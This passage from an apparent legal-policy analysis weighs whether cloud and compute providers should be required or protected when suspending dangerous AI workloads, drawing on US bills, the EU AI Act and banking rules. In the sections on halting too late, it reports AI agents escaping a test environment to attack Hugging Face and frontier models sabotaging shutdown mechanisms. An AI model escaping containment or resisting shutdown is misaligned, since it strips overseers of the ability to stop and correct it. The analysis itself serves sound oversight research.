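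Two cases under Rule 65 suggest how courts might approach this. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction against people who had posted defamatory comments on a complaints website. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the website's operator was not in active concert with the posters, because it had only left the comments up. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), record companies obtained an order against a pirate music site. A federal trial court in New York held that the order bound Cloudflare, an internet services company that kept directing visitors to the site after learning of the order.

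A cloud that supplies computing by the hour looks more like Cloudflare. The FRONTIER Act also omits the word "active", which may make it easier to cover a company that just continues as before. But "in concert" suggests some common purpose, and without such a limit the clause could extend to the electricity company. A colocation provider would have the best chance with this argument.

The table applies both July texts to five kinds of company.

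| Company | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that sells access to its model | Yes, above the revenue threshold | Yes, once the government serves the order |
| Cloud that resells the model | Yes, above the revenue threshold | Yes, if it knows of the order and keeps offering the model |
| Cloud that rents chips to the developer | Probably not, unless the Secretary changes the definition | Probably, if it knows of the order and keeps the workload running |
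| Colocation provider | Probably not, unless the Secretary changes the definition | Uncertain, even if it knows of the order |
| Cloud that hosts a model whose weights the developer has published | Yes, above the revenue threshold | Doubtful, because it may be acting independently of the developer |

The last row shows a gap in section 8. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run a copy. An order to the developer would not stop those copies, and companies that never dealt with the developer could deny acting in concert with it.

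### Obeying an order addressed to someone else

A cloud provider that wanted to obey a section 8 order might not know how, because the order would have to identify the developer and the model, describe the restrictions and set a timeline for compliance, but would not have to identify the provider or the machines. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not the provisional ones that precede them, so a provider might first hear of the emergency from its customer or the press.

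An order could also restrict only part of the developer's work, such as particular users, purposes or channels of access. A reseller could close its own channel quite easily. But a bare-metal provider usually cannot distinguish a prohibited use from a permitted one, so it might have to stop all of the developer's workloads.

The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless it exempted them. The provider would have no reliable way to recognize those either. Officials could solve much of this problem by telling the provider which machines to stop, but section 8 does not require them to.

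The government must serve the order on the developer first, so it cannot make the order effective by serving the cloud provider instead if the developer is abroad, or if the developer's staff have lost control of their own systems and are not answering. An independent provider would be most useful in those situations.

The penalties give a provider strong reasons to obey when in doubt. Anyone bound by the order who violated it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. That maximum exceeds the $6 million a day in rent from the assumed cluster, but it is about a quarter of the roughly $41 million a day that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, so the civil penalty alone might not outweigh the rent from a contract that large.

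A willful violation would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same punishment would apply to anyone who willfully directed or induced a violation, which could include an executive who told engineers to leave the machines on. The attorney general could also obtain an injunction without showing irreparable harm, which is normally required.

A provider that stopped the workload would still have to justify doing so to its customer. A section 8 order against OpenAI would not clearly fall within the exceptions for official orders in CoreWeave's contract, because it would require OpenAI to stop and would bind CoreWeave only if CoreWeave was acting in concert with OpenAI.

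Contract law generally excuses a company from doing what the law forbids. But to use that defense, CoreWeave would have to prove that the order bound it, and the bill leaves unclear whether it would. CoreWeave could ask the government to obtain an injunction naming it, which would satisfy the contract but might take hours or days. Congress could solve the problem more simply by letting the Secretary serve the order on the provider and stating that complying with it is not a breach of contract.

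### Immunity for auditors

The FRONTIER Act includes an immunity clause, but it protects auditors. Section 5 would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private auditor that assesses how they handle catastrophic risks. Federal and state courts could not hold a licensed auditor liable for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed.

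The only exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from the auditor's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, and could not demand the auditor's documents until the auditor had a chance to seek dismissal. An auditor that had complied with section 5 and the government's rules and recommendations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

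The bill should arguably treat auditors more generously than compute providers. It would create the auditors' job, and few firms might take it if a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. Compute providers are already in business and would need less encouragement. But a provider that obeys an emergency order also serves the public, and its customer may sue it for doing so. The bill leaves the provider to defend that lawsuit alone.

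The auditors' clause covers losses from the catastrophe itself. Copying it for compute providers would protect a provider against victims who complained that the provider had acted too late, but not against a developer suing over losses from a suspended training run. Providers need protection against both kinds of claim, and Congress would have to write the second protection from scratch.

### Could officials go directly to the cloud?

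The July FRONTIER Act would largely prevent officials from bypassing a frontier developer and ordering its cloud provider to turn off the chips. Section 8 would be the only means by which a federal official, including the President, could limit the developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This covers any action with that "purpose or effect", and turning off the developer's chips would certainly have that effect. A section 8 order must name a developer as its subject, so the government could reach the provider only through an order against the developer.

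The rule might even apply to an informal request, such as a phone call to a provider whose contract, like AWS's, lets it cut off a customer when the government asks. If it does, the bill would make the request unenforceable and let the developer sue. The bill does not settle whether a provider that had already complied would be liable to the developer.

Despite this exclusivity, the government could act against a provider or developer on other grounds, such as export controls. The rule applies only to the federal government, so a provider that suspended a customer on its own initiative would still rely on its contract.

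The July bill would leave states considerable freedom to regulate compute providers. It would override state rules for developers on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but a requirement that cluster operators be able to shut down workloads, like the one in SB 1047, probably falls outside those subjects. California's latest proposals, from November 2026, would also allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

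### The bills of late 2026

Neither July bill has become law. The July FRONTIER Act, now numbered H.R. 9925, had six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral on July 23 to the House committees responsible for energy and commerce and for science as the latest action. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

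The Senate was no quicker to act. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce his own kill-switch bill, but senators did not expect it or competing bills to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Much of the debate has since shifted to three newer proposals. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the revised bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

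*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Their main duties fall on developers, so the effect on a compute provider would depend on how each bill defines the regulated activity and whom its orders bind.

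The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The most important detail for a cloud provider is whether an order would still bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer. If that clause were removed without a replacement, the government would need a court injunction to compel an unwilling provider.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. A provider could check for that approval, as it could for the licenses that Heim and colleagues had in mind. But an approval requirement restricts providers only if it also prohibits them from hosting unapproved models, and S.5616 did not include that prohibition.

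Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

Two provisions of the SAFE AI Act could affect compute providers even if the Act never mentioned them. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing is one of the main inputs, and a provider's billing records show how much of it a developer has bought, so regulators checking compliance would have good reason to ask for those records.

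The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer facing that liability would want a runaway model stopped quickly, so it might agree to let its provider act without waiting for an official order. OpenAI's current contract with CoreWeave does not allow this.

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, and it was still a discussion draft in early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

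### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

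"Provider" here means roughly what Americans call a developer, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A cloud company does not meet this definition by renting out chips or by reselling another company's model under that company's name, but it would if it commissioned a model and sold it as its own.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

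Article 93 is less useful for stopping a workload, because it controls access to the market. The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not use it to halt an ordinary training run. A developer could also withdraw a model from sale in Europe while still running it in a Swedish data center for customers elsewhere. Article 93 would not require the data center's owner to turn the model off, or protect the owner for doing so.

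## Should suspension be a legal duty or a protected choice?

A legislature that wanted to give the Swedish data center's owner a duty to suspend, or protection for doing so, would have four main options:

- require the provider to obey an official order to suspend;
- require the provider to suspend when it knows of a serious danger itself;
- give the provider a safe harbor if it suspends voluntarily;
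- let the provider hold a workload briefly without liability, while an official decides whether to order a longer suspension.

Detailed proposals exist only for the official order. No one appears to have published a developed plan for applying any of the other three to compute providers, although parts of them are in research papers and in laws aimed at other companies.

### What the law gives a provider to lose

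As an illustration, suppose a provider believes that a workload is dangerous with probability p. If it leaves a dangerous workload running, it pays a penalty F. If it suspends a harmless one, it owes the customer damages L. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pF and suspending has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so suspending is cheaper when p is greater than L/(L + F).

For a three-day halt of the 100,000-chip cluster, L is $18 million if it equals the rent for those days, and F is $30 million if the July FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day applies throughout.

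| Legal position | L | F | Provider suspends when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for a mistaken suspension, no duty to suspend | $18 million | $0 | 100%, so never |
| Duty to suspend, and liability for a mistake | $18 million | $30 million | 37.5% |
| Duty to suspend, and full immunity | $0 | $30 million | 0% |
| No duty and no liability | $0 | $0 | No threshold, since the law favors neither choice |

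A provider with a legal duty to suspend and full immunity for doing so would suspend on the slightest suspicion, because it would not have to pay for a mistaken suspension. Online platforms in a similar position have taken down lawful material.

The greater the potential damage, the less certain a provider needs to be before suspending a workload. At the revenue assumed earlier, a mistaken three-day halt costs the customer about $30 million. If a dangerous workload would do $1 billion of damage, suspending is worthwhile once the probability that the workload is dangerous passes 30/(30 + 1,000), or about 3%. If it would do $100 million of damage, the threshold is about 23%. A provider facing both the duty and the liability would wait too long in either case.

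A legislature could also lower the threshold without granting full immunity. Capping the provider's liability at $900,000 would bring it down to 3%, as would keeping the liability at $18 million and raising the penalty to $600 million. The cap seems more realistic, though no legislature would know the likely damage in advance.

### Rent, reputation and conflicts of interest

The calculation leaves out the provider's lost revenue. Under a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, a permitted suspension usually cancels the fees, so the provider would lose another $18 million whether or not the workload was dangerous. That raises the threshold from 37.5% to 75% for a provider with a duty and liability, and from zero to 60% for one with a duty and full immunity. A provider with immunity but no duty would lose $18 million by suspending and nothing by waiting, so it would never have a financial reason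 to suspend. The AWS form avoids this problem by letting the provider keep billing.

Concern for reputation can either encourage or discourage suspension. A cloud company that wrongly suspends a large customer will find it harder to sign others, but a company that knowingly hosted an attack on hospitals would also lose business, and the victims might sue it. These pressures help explain why providers already cut off abusive customers without a general duty to do so. Heim and colleagues described the practice as widespread.

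Some providers compete with their customers. Google and SpaceX both rent computing to Anthropic and develop rival models. Suppose interrupting a competitor's service is worth $6 million to the provider. The threshold under a duty with liability then falls from 37.5% to 25%. With full immunity, the provider would profit from suspending a workload it knew to be harmless. A good-faith requirement would forbid this, but a customer would struggle to prove a bad motive if the provider could also point to a genuine warning.

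An investment in the customer has less predictable effects. If a provider owned a $50 billion stake in a developer and news of a halt cut the developer's value by 1%, the provider would lose $500 million on paper, far more than any sum in the table. But it would lose $10 billion if it let a disaster happen that cut the developer's value by 20%. With those numbers, the stake alone would justify a halt once the probability of a disaster passed 5%. Executives might not reason this way during an emergency, especially if the developer was assuring them that nothing was wrong.

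Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that American and British competition authorities were already looking into ties between cloud providers and AI developers. They expected their own scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only the largest providers and customers. That limit is less reassuring for emergency suspensions, because the largest AI customers are the most likely to compete with their providers or to have sold them shares.

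A legislature could require a provider to disclose its interests whenever it suspends a customer. The legislature could also deny immunity to a provider that sells a competing model, unless an official had confirmed the suspension.

### Obeying an official order

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, is the fullest proposal. It would let the agency that oversees an AI system order companies to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Recipients would include compute providers, services that host models, and the gateways that carry an AI agent's requests to its tools. Orders would have to limit disruption to other users, and affected companies could seek prompt review. Perez would also require everyone who controls a point where a system can be halted to keep a working means of halting it.

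In Britain, ControlAI and Lord Clement-Jones support the same basic design.

The main argument for an official order is that a government can gather evidence no single provider has. It can question the developer, consult outside evaluators and draw on intelligence, and then send the same instruction to every provider involved. Someone accountable to the public makes the decision. The provider does not have to estimate p, because it is penalized for disobeying whether or not the workload was dangerous.

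The provider would still need protection from its customer. On the assumed figures, a provider that was certain the order was a mistake could lose $18 million in rent by obeying it, plus $18 million in damages if no court excused the breach. That total of $36 million is more than the $30 million that disobeying would cost. With immunity, obeying would cost only the $18 million in rent.

The order also needs a clear penalty for ignoring it. In the text published by the UK Parliament, NC12 would have made it an offence for an operator to neglect its preparations for a shutdown, but it did not expressly make it an offence to ignore the order itself.

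Officials can act quickly. Perez describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models, three days after Anthropic released one of them to the public. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Full access did not return until July 1. A compute provider would know even less about the users than Anthropic did, so a narrow order to a provider could easily have the same broad effect.

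Speed does not help, however, if officials do not know where to send the order. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, even an official with full emergency powers would not have known which data center to call.

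### Acting on what the provider knows

A duty based on the provider's own knowledge could work sooner, because its engineers might see attack traffic leaving a cluster hours before any official hears of it. A safe harbor would allow the provider to suspend the workload, but the provider could still choose to keep it running for the revenue. A duty would remove that choice, and the penalty would give the provider's lawyers a reason to respond at any hour.

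Heim and colleagues came closest to proposing a duty to suspend when they suggested that providers restrict customers based on the providers' own checks. They did not specify what a provider must know, or how certain it must be, before it has to act.

Some AI laws already impose comparable duties on other companies. The EU AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system may present a risk. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires AI developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Perez criticizes the European duty because the company decides for itself whether the danger is great enough, and because the Act gives it no independent means of finding out.

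A compute provider with a bare-metal contract would be in an even worse position, because it can see so little of its customer's work. A duty that depends on knowledge would also give providers a reason to learn as little as possible. Regulators would have to prove what the provider knew. If they could do so only half the time, the expected penalty in the illustration would fall to $15 million and the threshold would rise from 37.5% to about 55%.

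Extending the duty to dangers the provider should have known about would close that loophole, but it would push providers to inspect their customers' work. Developers that pay for confidentiality, as OpenAI does, would reasonably object, since model weights and training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

A narrower duty looks more workable. It could apply only when a provider can see signs of danger without opening the customer's data, such as a flood of attack traffic from the cluster, or when the developer directly states that it has lost control of a model. This duty would miss many dangers, including nearly everything that might go wrong inside a training run, but a provider would know when it applied, and a rival could not trigger it with an anonymous email.

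### Protecting providers that volunteer

A safe harbor is meant for providers that want to suspend a workload but fear a lawsuit, as CoreWeave might under its contract with OpenAI. A statute could shield a provider from damages if it acted in good faith on reasonable evidence, told the customer promptly and went no further than the danger required. AWS's standard contract gives it similar protection, and a US statute protects banks that report suspicious transactions.

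A protected choice is also the easiest design to put into practice. It needs no new agency and no officials on call overnight. Legislators would not have to predict every kind of emergency, because they would be permitting suspension rather than penalizing providers that fail to suspend. A provider that misused the protection would lose it and would probably lose customers as well.

No one appears to have published a detailed proposal for a safe harbor for compute providers. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to add safety conditions to their terms of service, but those conditions would not help a provider whose customer had negotiated them out of its contract. Perez lists liability for a wrongful stop among the questions a law must settle, but does not propose immunity for the companies that carry one out.

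A safe harbor is weak because it gives providers no reason to suspend a workload. A provider that loses rent during a suspension will want some other motive, and the strongest is likely to be rivalry. A safe harbor on its own could therefore be most useful to the providers whose judgment is least trustworthy.

Voluntary action is also hard to coordinate. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". If a dangerous model were running at six providers and one declined to suspend it, a safe harbor would offer no way to compel that provider to act.

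### A short hold, then an official decision

The combined design would let a provider suspend a workload immediately, with immunity, if it notified a designated agency at the same time. The agency would then have a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, to replace the suspension with an official order or release the workload. The people closest to the machines would make the urgent decision, but an official with better evidence would decide whether the suspension should continue.

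A short hold also makes mistakes cheaper. On the assumed figures, a mistaken one-day hold would cost $6 million in rent and about $10 million in the customer's revenue, a third of the cost of a three-day suspension. The time limit would make the hold less useful to a rival too, particularly if the law barred a second hold on the same evidence.

Two published ideas resemble parts of this design. Heim and colleagues suggested limiting a suspicious workload during an investigation, but without a deadline or immunity. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that frontier developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency then coordinate an emergency containment if appropriate. That proposal relies on the developer to report and gives no one special protection for suspending a workload in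 the meantime.

That proposal also defines an incident broadly, as any event that weakens a claim in the system's "national security case", the argument that the system does not endanger national security. That definition may be sensible for triggering a report, which costs little, but it would be far too loose for triggering a hold that costs $16 million a day.

The design depends on what happens to a hold if the agency fails to decide in time. If the hold expires automatically, an overworked office could release a dangerous workload by accident, but if it continues, a provider's guess can keep a workload suspended indefinitely without any official's approval. Automatic expiry is probably the better rule, because it gives the agency a strong reason to keep qualified people on duty. An agency might also extend holds too readily, since it would face more criticism for restarting a workload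 that later did harm than for leaving a harmless one switched off.

An optional hold would not solve the problem of lost rent. A legislature could make holds compulsory in response to the few facts that a provider can easily observe, such as attack traffic, and optional for everything else. That version would combine limited forms of all four designs and would be the hardest to draft.

### Would a halt at the data center come too late?

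An AI system may already have spread or done its damage by the time a provider acts. The UK government made a similar argument when it rejected the kill switch.

Perez shows that the problem can arise even within a single AI agent. An agent combines a model that produces instructions with an ordinary program that carries them out, and the two often run on different companies' servers. If a provider stops the model, the program may still complete the instructions it has already received. If a provider shuts down the program's server, someone may restart the program elsewhere. Neither step reverses messages the agent has sent or payments it has made, and a sudden power cut can destroy the logs investigators would need.

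According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), authorities could shut down an AI fairly easily if it ran only in data centers. Once it had spread widely to personal computers and other machines, shutting it down might not be feasible at all. The paper suggests further study of options such as switching off parts of the electrical grid, which seems more disruptive than halting the AI early at the data center.

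A halt that misses some copies may still prevent much harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model does $10 million of damage an hour for 24 hours, or $240 million in total. If providers stop 70% of its copies after six hours, the total falls to $114 million. A partial halt is much less effective against a system that can replace the stopped copies. If the number of copies doubles every two hours, the remaining 30% will grow back to the original number in about three and a half hours. The delay would help only if defenders used it to find the remaining copies or protect their targets.

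*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes eradicating an AI system from containing it, which means the system may still exist but can no longer operate freely. However, the paper requires decisive containment to end the system's ability to proliferate locally and globally, so one provider's suspension would usually be only a first step.

Some researchers propose stopping the other copies through the chips themselves, using processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization. Because the chips would stop by default, no one would have to find each data center in time. Perez points out that someone would still have to decide whether to renew the authorization, and on what evidence. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep running.

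Unlike anyone else who might stop a model, a provider has controls that do not depend on the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial, and the comparable rate in a set of more realistic scenarios was about 16%. A model that can disable a shutdown script on its own server still cannot prevent a technician from disconnecting the cluster, unless it has also broken into the provider's systems.

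The provider must also have a working way to disconnect a workload, and in practice this may be lacking more often than legal authority. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm, of which 1,213 remained in the final analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle and the system was an autonomous agent or had caused physical harm, people usually lacked the technical means to stop it rather than the legal authority. Few of these cases involved anything like a frontier model in a large data center, so the figures are only suggestive. But they support pairing any of the four designs with a duty to maintain the technical ability to suspend workloads, because neither an order nor an immunity will help a provider that discovers during an emergency that it cannot isolate the right machines.

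## What do bank reporting rules and asset freezes show?

Banks have worked under versions of these designs for decades. A US bank must report suspicious customers and is immune from lawsuits over its reports. A British bank pauses a suspicious payment until officials answer or a deadline passes. Banks in most countries freeze the property of anyone on their government's sanctions list. Legislators or judges in each system had to decide what an innocent customer can claim when the bank makes a mistake, and they reached different answers.

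### Suspicious-activity reports in the United States

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. The bank must file within thirty days of detecting the suspicious facts, and in some situations it must also telephone the authorities immediately, according to the opinion in *Whitney Nat. Bank* (vLex). Investigators can then search the reports and decide which to pursue.

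A bank may not tell a customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR), and an employee who willfully does so commits a federal crime. Many banks responded by telling customers almost nothing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, collected complaints from people whose banks had suspended or closed their accounts and refused to explain why. In September 2026, FinCEN and four other regulators tried to correct this with the *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (FinCEN, 2026). A bank must still hide the existence of a report, but it may discuss the underlying facts. For example, the regulators now expressly allow a bank to tell a customer that a restriction may relate to suspected fraud, or to ask where the money came from, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

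A compute provider could not keep a suspension secret for long, because the developer's engineers would notice that their machines had stopped. They would also need to know the reason to fix the problem. A law for compute providers could follow the regulators' distinction by keeping a report to the authorities confidential while letting the provider explain the suspension.

Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) points out that a bank may file a report without taking any action on the customer's account. Under the safe harbor in 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a bank that discloses "any possible violation of law or regulation" to a government agency is not liable to anyone "for such disclosure" or for failing to tell the customer about it. The text does not mention closing the account or holding a payment. If Congress copied it for compute providers, a provider could safely report that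 a customer's model was attacking hospitals but would have no new protection for switching the model off.

### Must the bank believe its own report?

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the safe harbor protects a bank that reports a customer in bad faith. The Eleventh Circuit read it most strictly in *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997). According to Patricia Lopez's complaint, her bank gave federal agents the details of wire transfers to her account twice solely on their "verbal instructions" and a third time under a seizure warrant. The government took the balance of about $271,000 and returned about $163,000 after a settlement.

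The court held that the warrant protected the bank but the verbal instructions did not. To qualify for protection, the bank needed either a good-faith suspicion of its own or legal authority, such as a statute or court order. A safe harbor on the *Lopez* model would therefore not cover a compute provider that suspended a customer after a phone call from an official, unless the official had given the provider reason to suspect something. The provider's contract might still allow the suspension, as the AWS terms appear to.

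In a second case, the Eleventh Circuit considered how widely a bank may act on one suspicion. BankAtlantic had noticed unusual movements of money and gave agents access to information on about 1,100 accounts. Agents seized the accounts and, according to the complaint, later released 400 to 600 of them because they had no connection with money laundering. The court required a good-faith reason to link each account to the suspicious activity. A provider that traced an attack to one cluster and then suspended all of the developer's jobs would face the objection that it had no such reason for each job. It might have a good answer if the developer managed all the clusters through one compromised system.

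Two other appeals courts refused to require good faith. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the bank grew concerned about transfers from customer accounts that had gone unclaimed for years. According to Quimbee's *Lee v. Bankers Trust*, an employee blamed the transfers on a managing director, Let Lee, who denied it. Lee sued over what the bank allegedly told the authorities. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, called the safe harbor "an unqualified privilege" and noted that its text never mentions good faith.

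The First Circuit, based in Boston, agreed in 2003. FindLaw's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* describes how Palmer Stoutt deposited a $300,000 check drawn on an account without enough money to cover it. He was the victim of a scam and expected the money to arrive in time. The bank reported suspected check fraud, the FBI arrested Stoutt and a grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. The court rejected his claim against the bank. Congress had removed a good-faith requirement from an earlier draft of the law. With such a requirement, even a bank that had done nothing wrong might have to go to trial, because judges find it hard to dismiss a case early when the dispute is over what someone honestly believed.

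The First Circuit's *AER Advisors, Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019) shows how far this protection extends. Two investors and their adviser alleged that Fidelity had lent out the investors' shares without permission, helped cause a sudden rise in the price, and then reported the investors for market manipulation to hide its own misconduct. One investor and the adviser each spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the investigations that followed, and no agency brought a case against them. The court assumed all of this was true and still dismissed the lawsuit. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2020, according to Jones Day (2020), Fidelity's law firm, so the appeals courts remain divided.

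SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argued for the broad reading in *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* (2018). It warned that a narrower safe harbor would expose firms to regulatory action if they did not report and to expensive lawsuits if they did. Compute providers could make the same argument. But a provider that competes with its customer could use such immunity much as Fidelity allegedly did.

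The *Stoutt* court was less worried about false reports because the authorities normally investigate before they act on one. That is a good reason to give providers generous immunity for reporting a customer, but not for suspending one, since a suspension stops the customer's work before any official has looked at the evidence. Criminal penalties for lying to the government would still deter some abuse, but they would not compensate the customer. Congress could reasonably give compute providers full immunity for reports, but protect a suspension only if the provider acted in good faith and the danger was linked to the machines.

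### Paused payments in Britain

British law goes further than a reporting duty, because a bank that processes a payment it suspects of involving criminal property can itself commit a money-laundering offense. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it can avoid this by asking for official consent:

1. The bank holds the payment and sends a report to the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime.
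2. The agency has seven working days to refuse consent, counting from the first working day after the report. If it does not answer, the bank may treat that as consent.
3. If the agency refuses in time, the bank must wait another 31 days while the authorities decide whether to ask a court to freeze the money.
4. If those days pass without a court order, the bank may make the payment. Since 2017, a court has also been able to extend the wait, by up to 186 further days.

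The bank needs very little evidence. English courts treat suspicion as a belief that crime is more than a fanciful possibility, and do not require reasonable grounds for it.

Jayesh Shah, a customer of HSBC's private bank in London, tested the bank's protection by claiming $300 million from it. According to Brett Wilson's *Claim against bank arising from suspicious activity reports fails*, he tried to send $28 million to a Swiss account in 2006. HSBC suspected that the money came from crime and reported him, then made four more reports over the next five months. When he asked about the delays, it told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. According to Mondaq's *Shah v HSBC concludes in vindication for banks*, Shah therefore could not answer questions from Zimbabwe's central bank, and the authorities there seized his investments.

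The Court of Appeal's *Shah v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Limited* (2010) ruled that Shah could make HSBC prove at trial that it had suspected him. HSBC did so, and the High Court's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012) rejected both of his complaints, about the delay and about the bank's silence. The judge found an implied term in the contract that let the bank refuse a suspicious payment while it waited for consent. A customer in Shah's position therefore recovers nothing for the delay, even if the suspicion was wrong. If the bank cannot prove that it had any suspicion, the customer can still sue for breach of contract.

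Money Laundering Bulletin's *Shah v HSBC ends in total legal victory* reports that HSBC established its protection only after four and a half years of litigation and a 27-day trial. In 2015 Parliament added a clause that rules out civil liability for good-faith reports. Like the American safe harbor, the clause refers to the disclosure and not to the delay.

A compute provider could not count on a court to imply a similar term. CMS's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* notes that HSBC's terms did not expressly permit the delay, so the judge was filling a gap in the contract. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has a closed list of exceptions, which leaves no comparable gap. HSBC could also argue that making the payment might have been a crime. A compute provider could not use that argument unless a statute prohibited running a dangerous workload.

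The British system is the closest working model for the short hold followed by an official decision. If the agency doesn't answer in time, the payment can go ahead. But the system's deadlines suit payments much better than computing. The agency has seven working days to answer, which is at least nine calendar days, and a hold that long would cost the customer with 100,000 chips $54 million in rent. If the agency refused, the hold would last another 31 days and cost another $186 million. A legislature that copied the procedure for AI workloads would need to replace the first deadline with one measured in hours.

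### Sanctions freezes

A sanctions freeze begins when a government lists a person, so the bank needs no suspicion of its own. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the main list. Banks check their customers' names against it and must also identify companies at least half owned by listed people. When a customer matches, the bank moves the money to a blocked account that earns interest and reports the freeze to OFAC within ten business days. The customer still owns the money but cannot use it without a license. The freeze lasts until OFAC lifts it, which can take years.

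A bank that lets a listed person's money through can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know the person was listed. Most of these freezes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects banks that comply. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), complying with an instruction is, to the extent of the compliance, a "full acquittance and discharge" of the bank's obligation to its customer. Under the same provision, no one is liable for anything they do or omit in good faith under the act and in reliance on it.

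The discharge clause would be especially useful to compute providers because it deals with the contract directly. A provider with terms like CoreWeave's would no longer owe the customer the service that the order prohibited.

Some providers may already have this protection when they restrict foreign customers. The January 2021 order on cloud accounts linked to malicious cyber activity relies on the same act, so the act's good-faith clause should protect a provider that follows instructions under that order. But the act is a poor basis for suspending an American developer. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the blocking power covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

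European law gives banks less protection. The EU's 2014 regulation on Russian sanctions, for example, shields a bank that freezes funds in good faith, unless someone proves that it did so through negligence. Suppose a bank freezes the account of a customer who shares a name with a listed person, without comparing the birth date in its own files with the one on the list. An American bank could argue that it made an honest mistake, but a European bank would probably be liable because a simple check would have prevented the freeze.

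The table compares what happens in each system when the customer turns out to be innocent.

| Rule | What the bank does | Is the bank protected from the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| US reports, under *Lee* and *Stoutt* | Informs the government | Yes, even if it acted maliciously |
| US reports, under *Lopez* | Informs the government | Only with a good-faith suspicion or legal authority |
| UK consent regime, after *Shah* | Holds the payment and asks for consent | Yes, if it can prove that it really suspected the customer |
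| US sanctions | Freezes the property | Yes, if it relied on the act or an official instruction in good faith |
| EU sanctions | Freezes the property | Yes, unless someone proves negligence |

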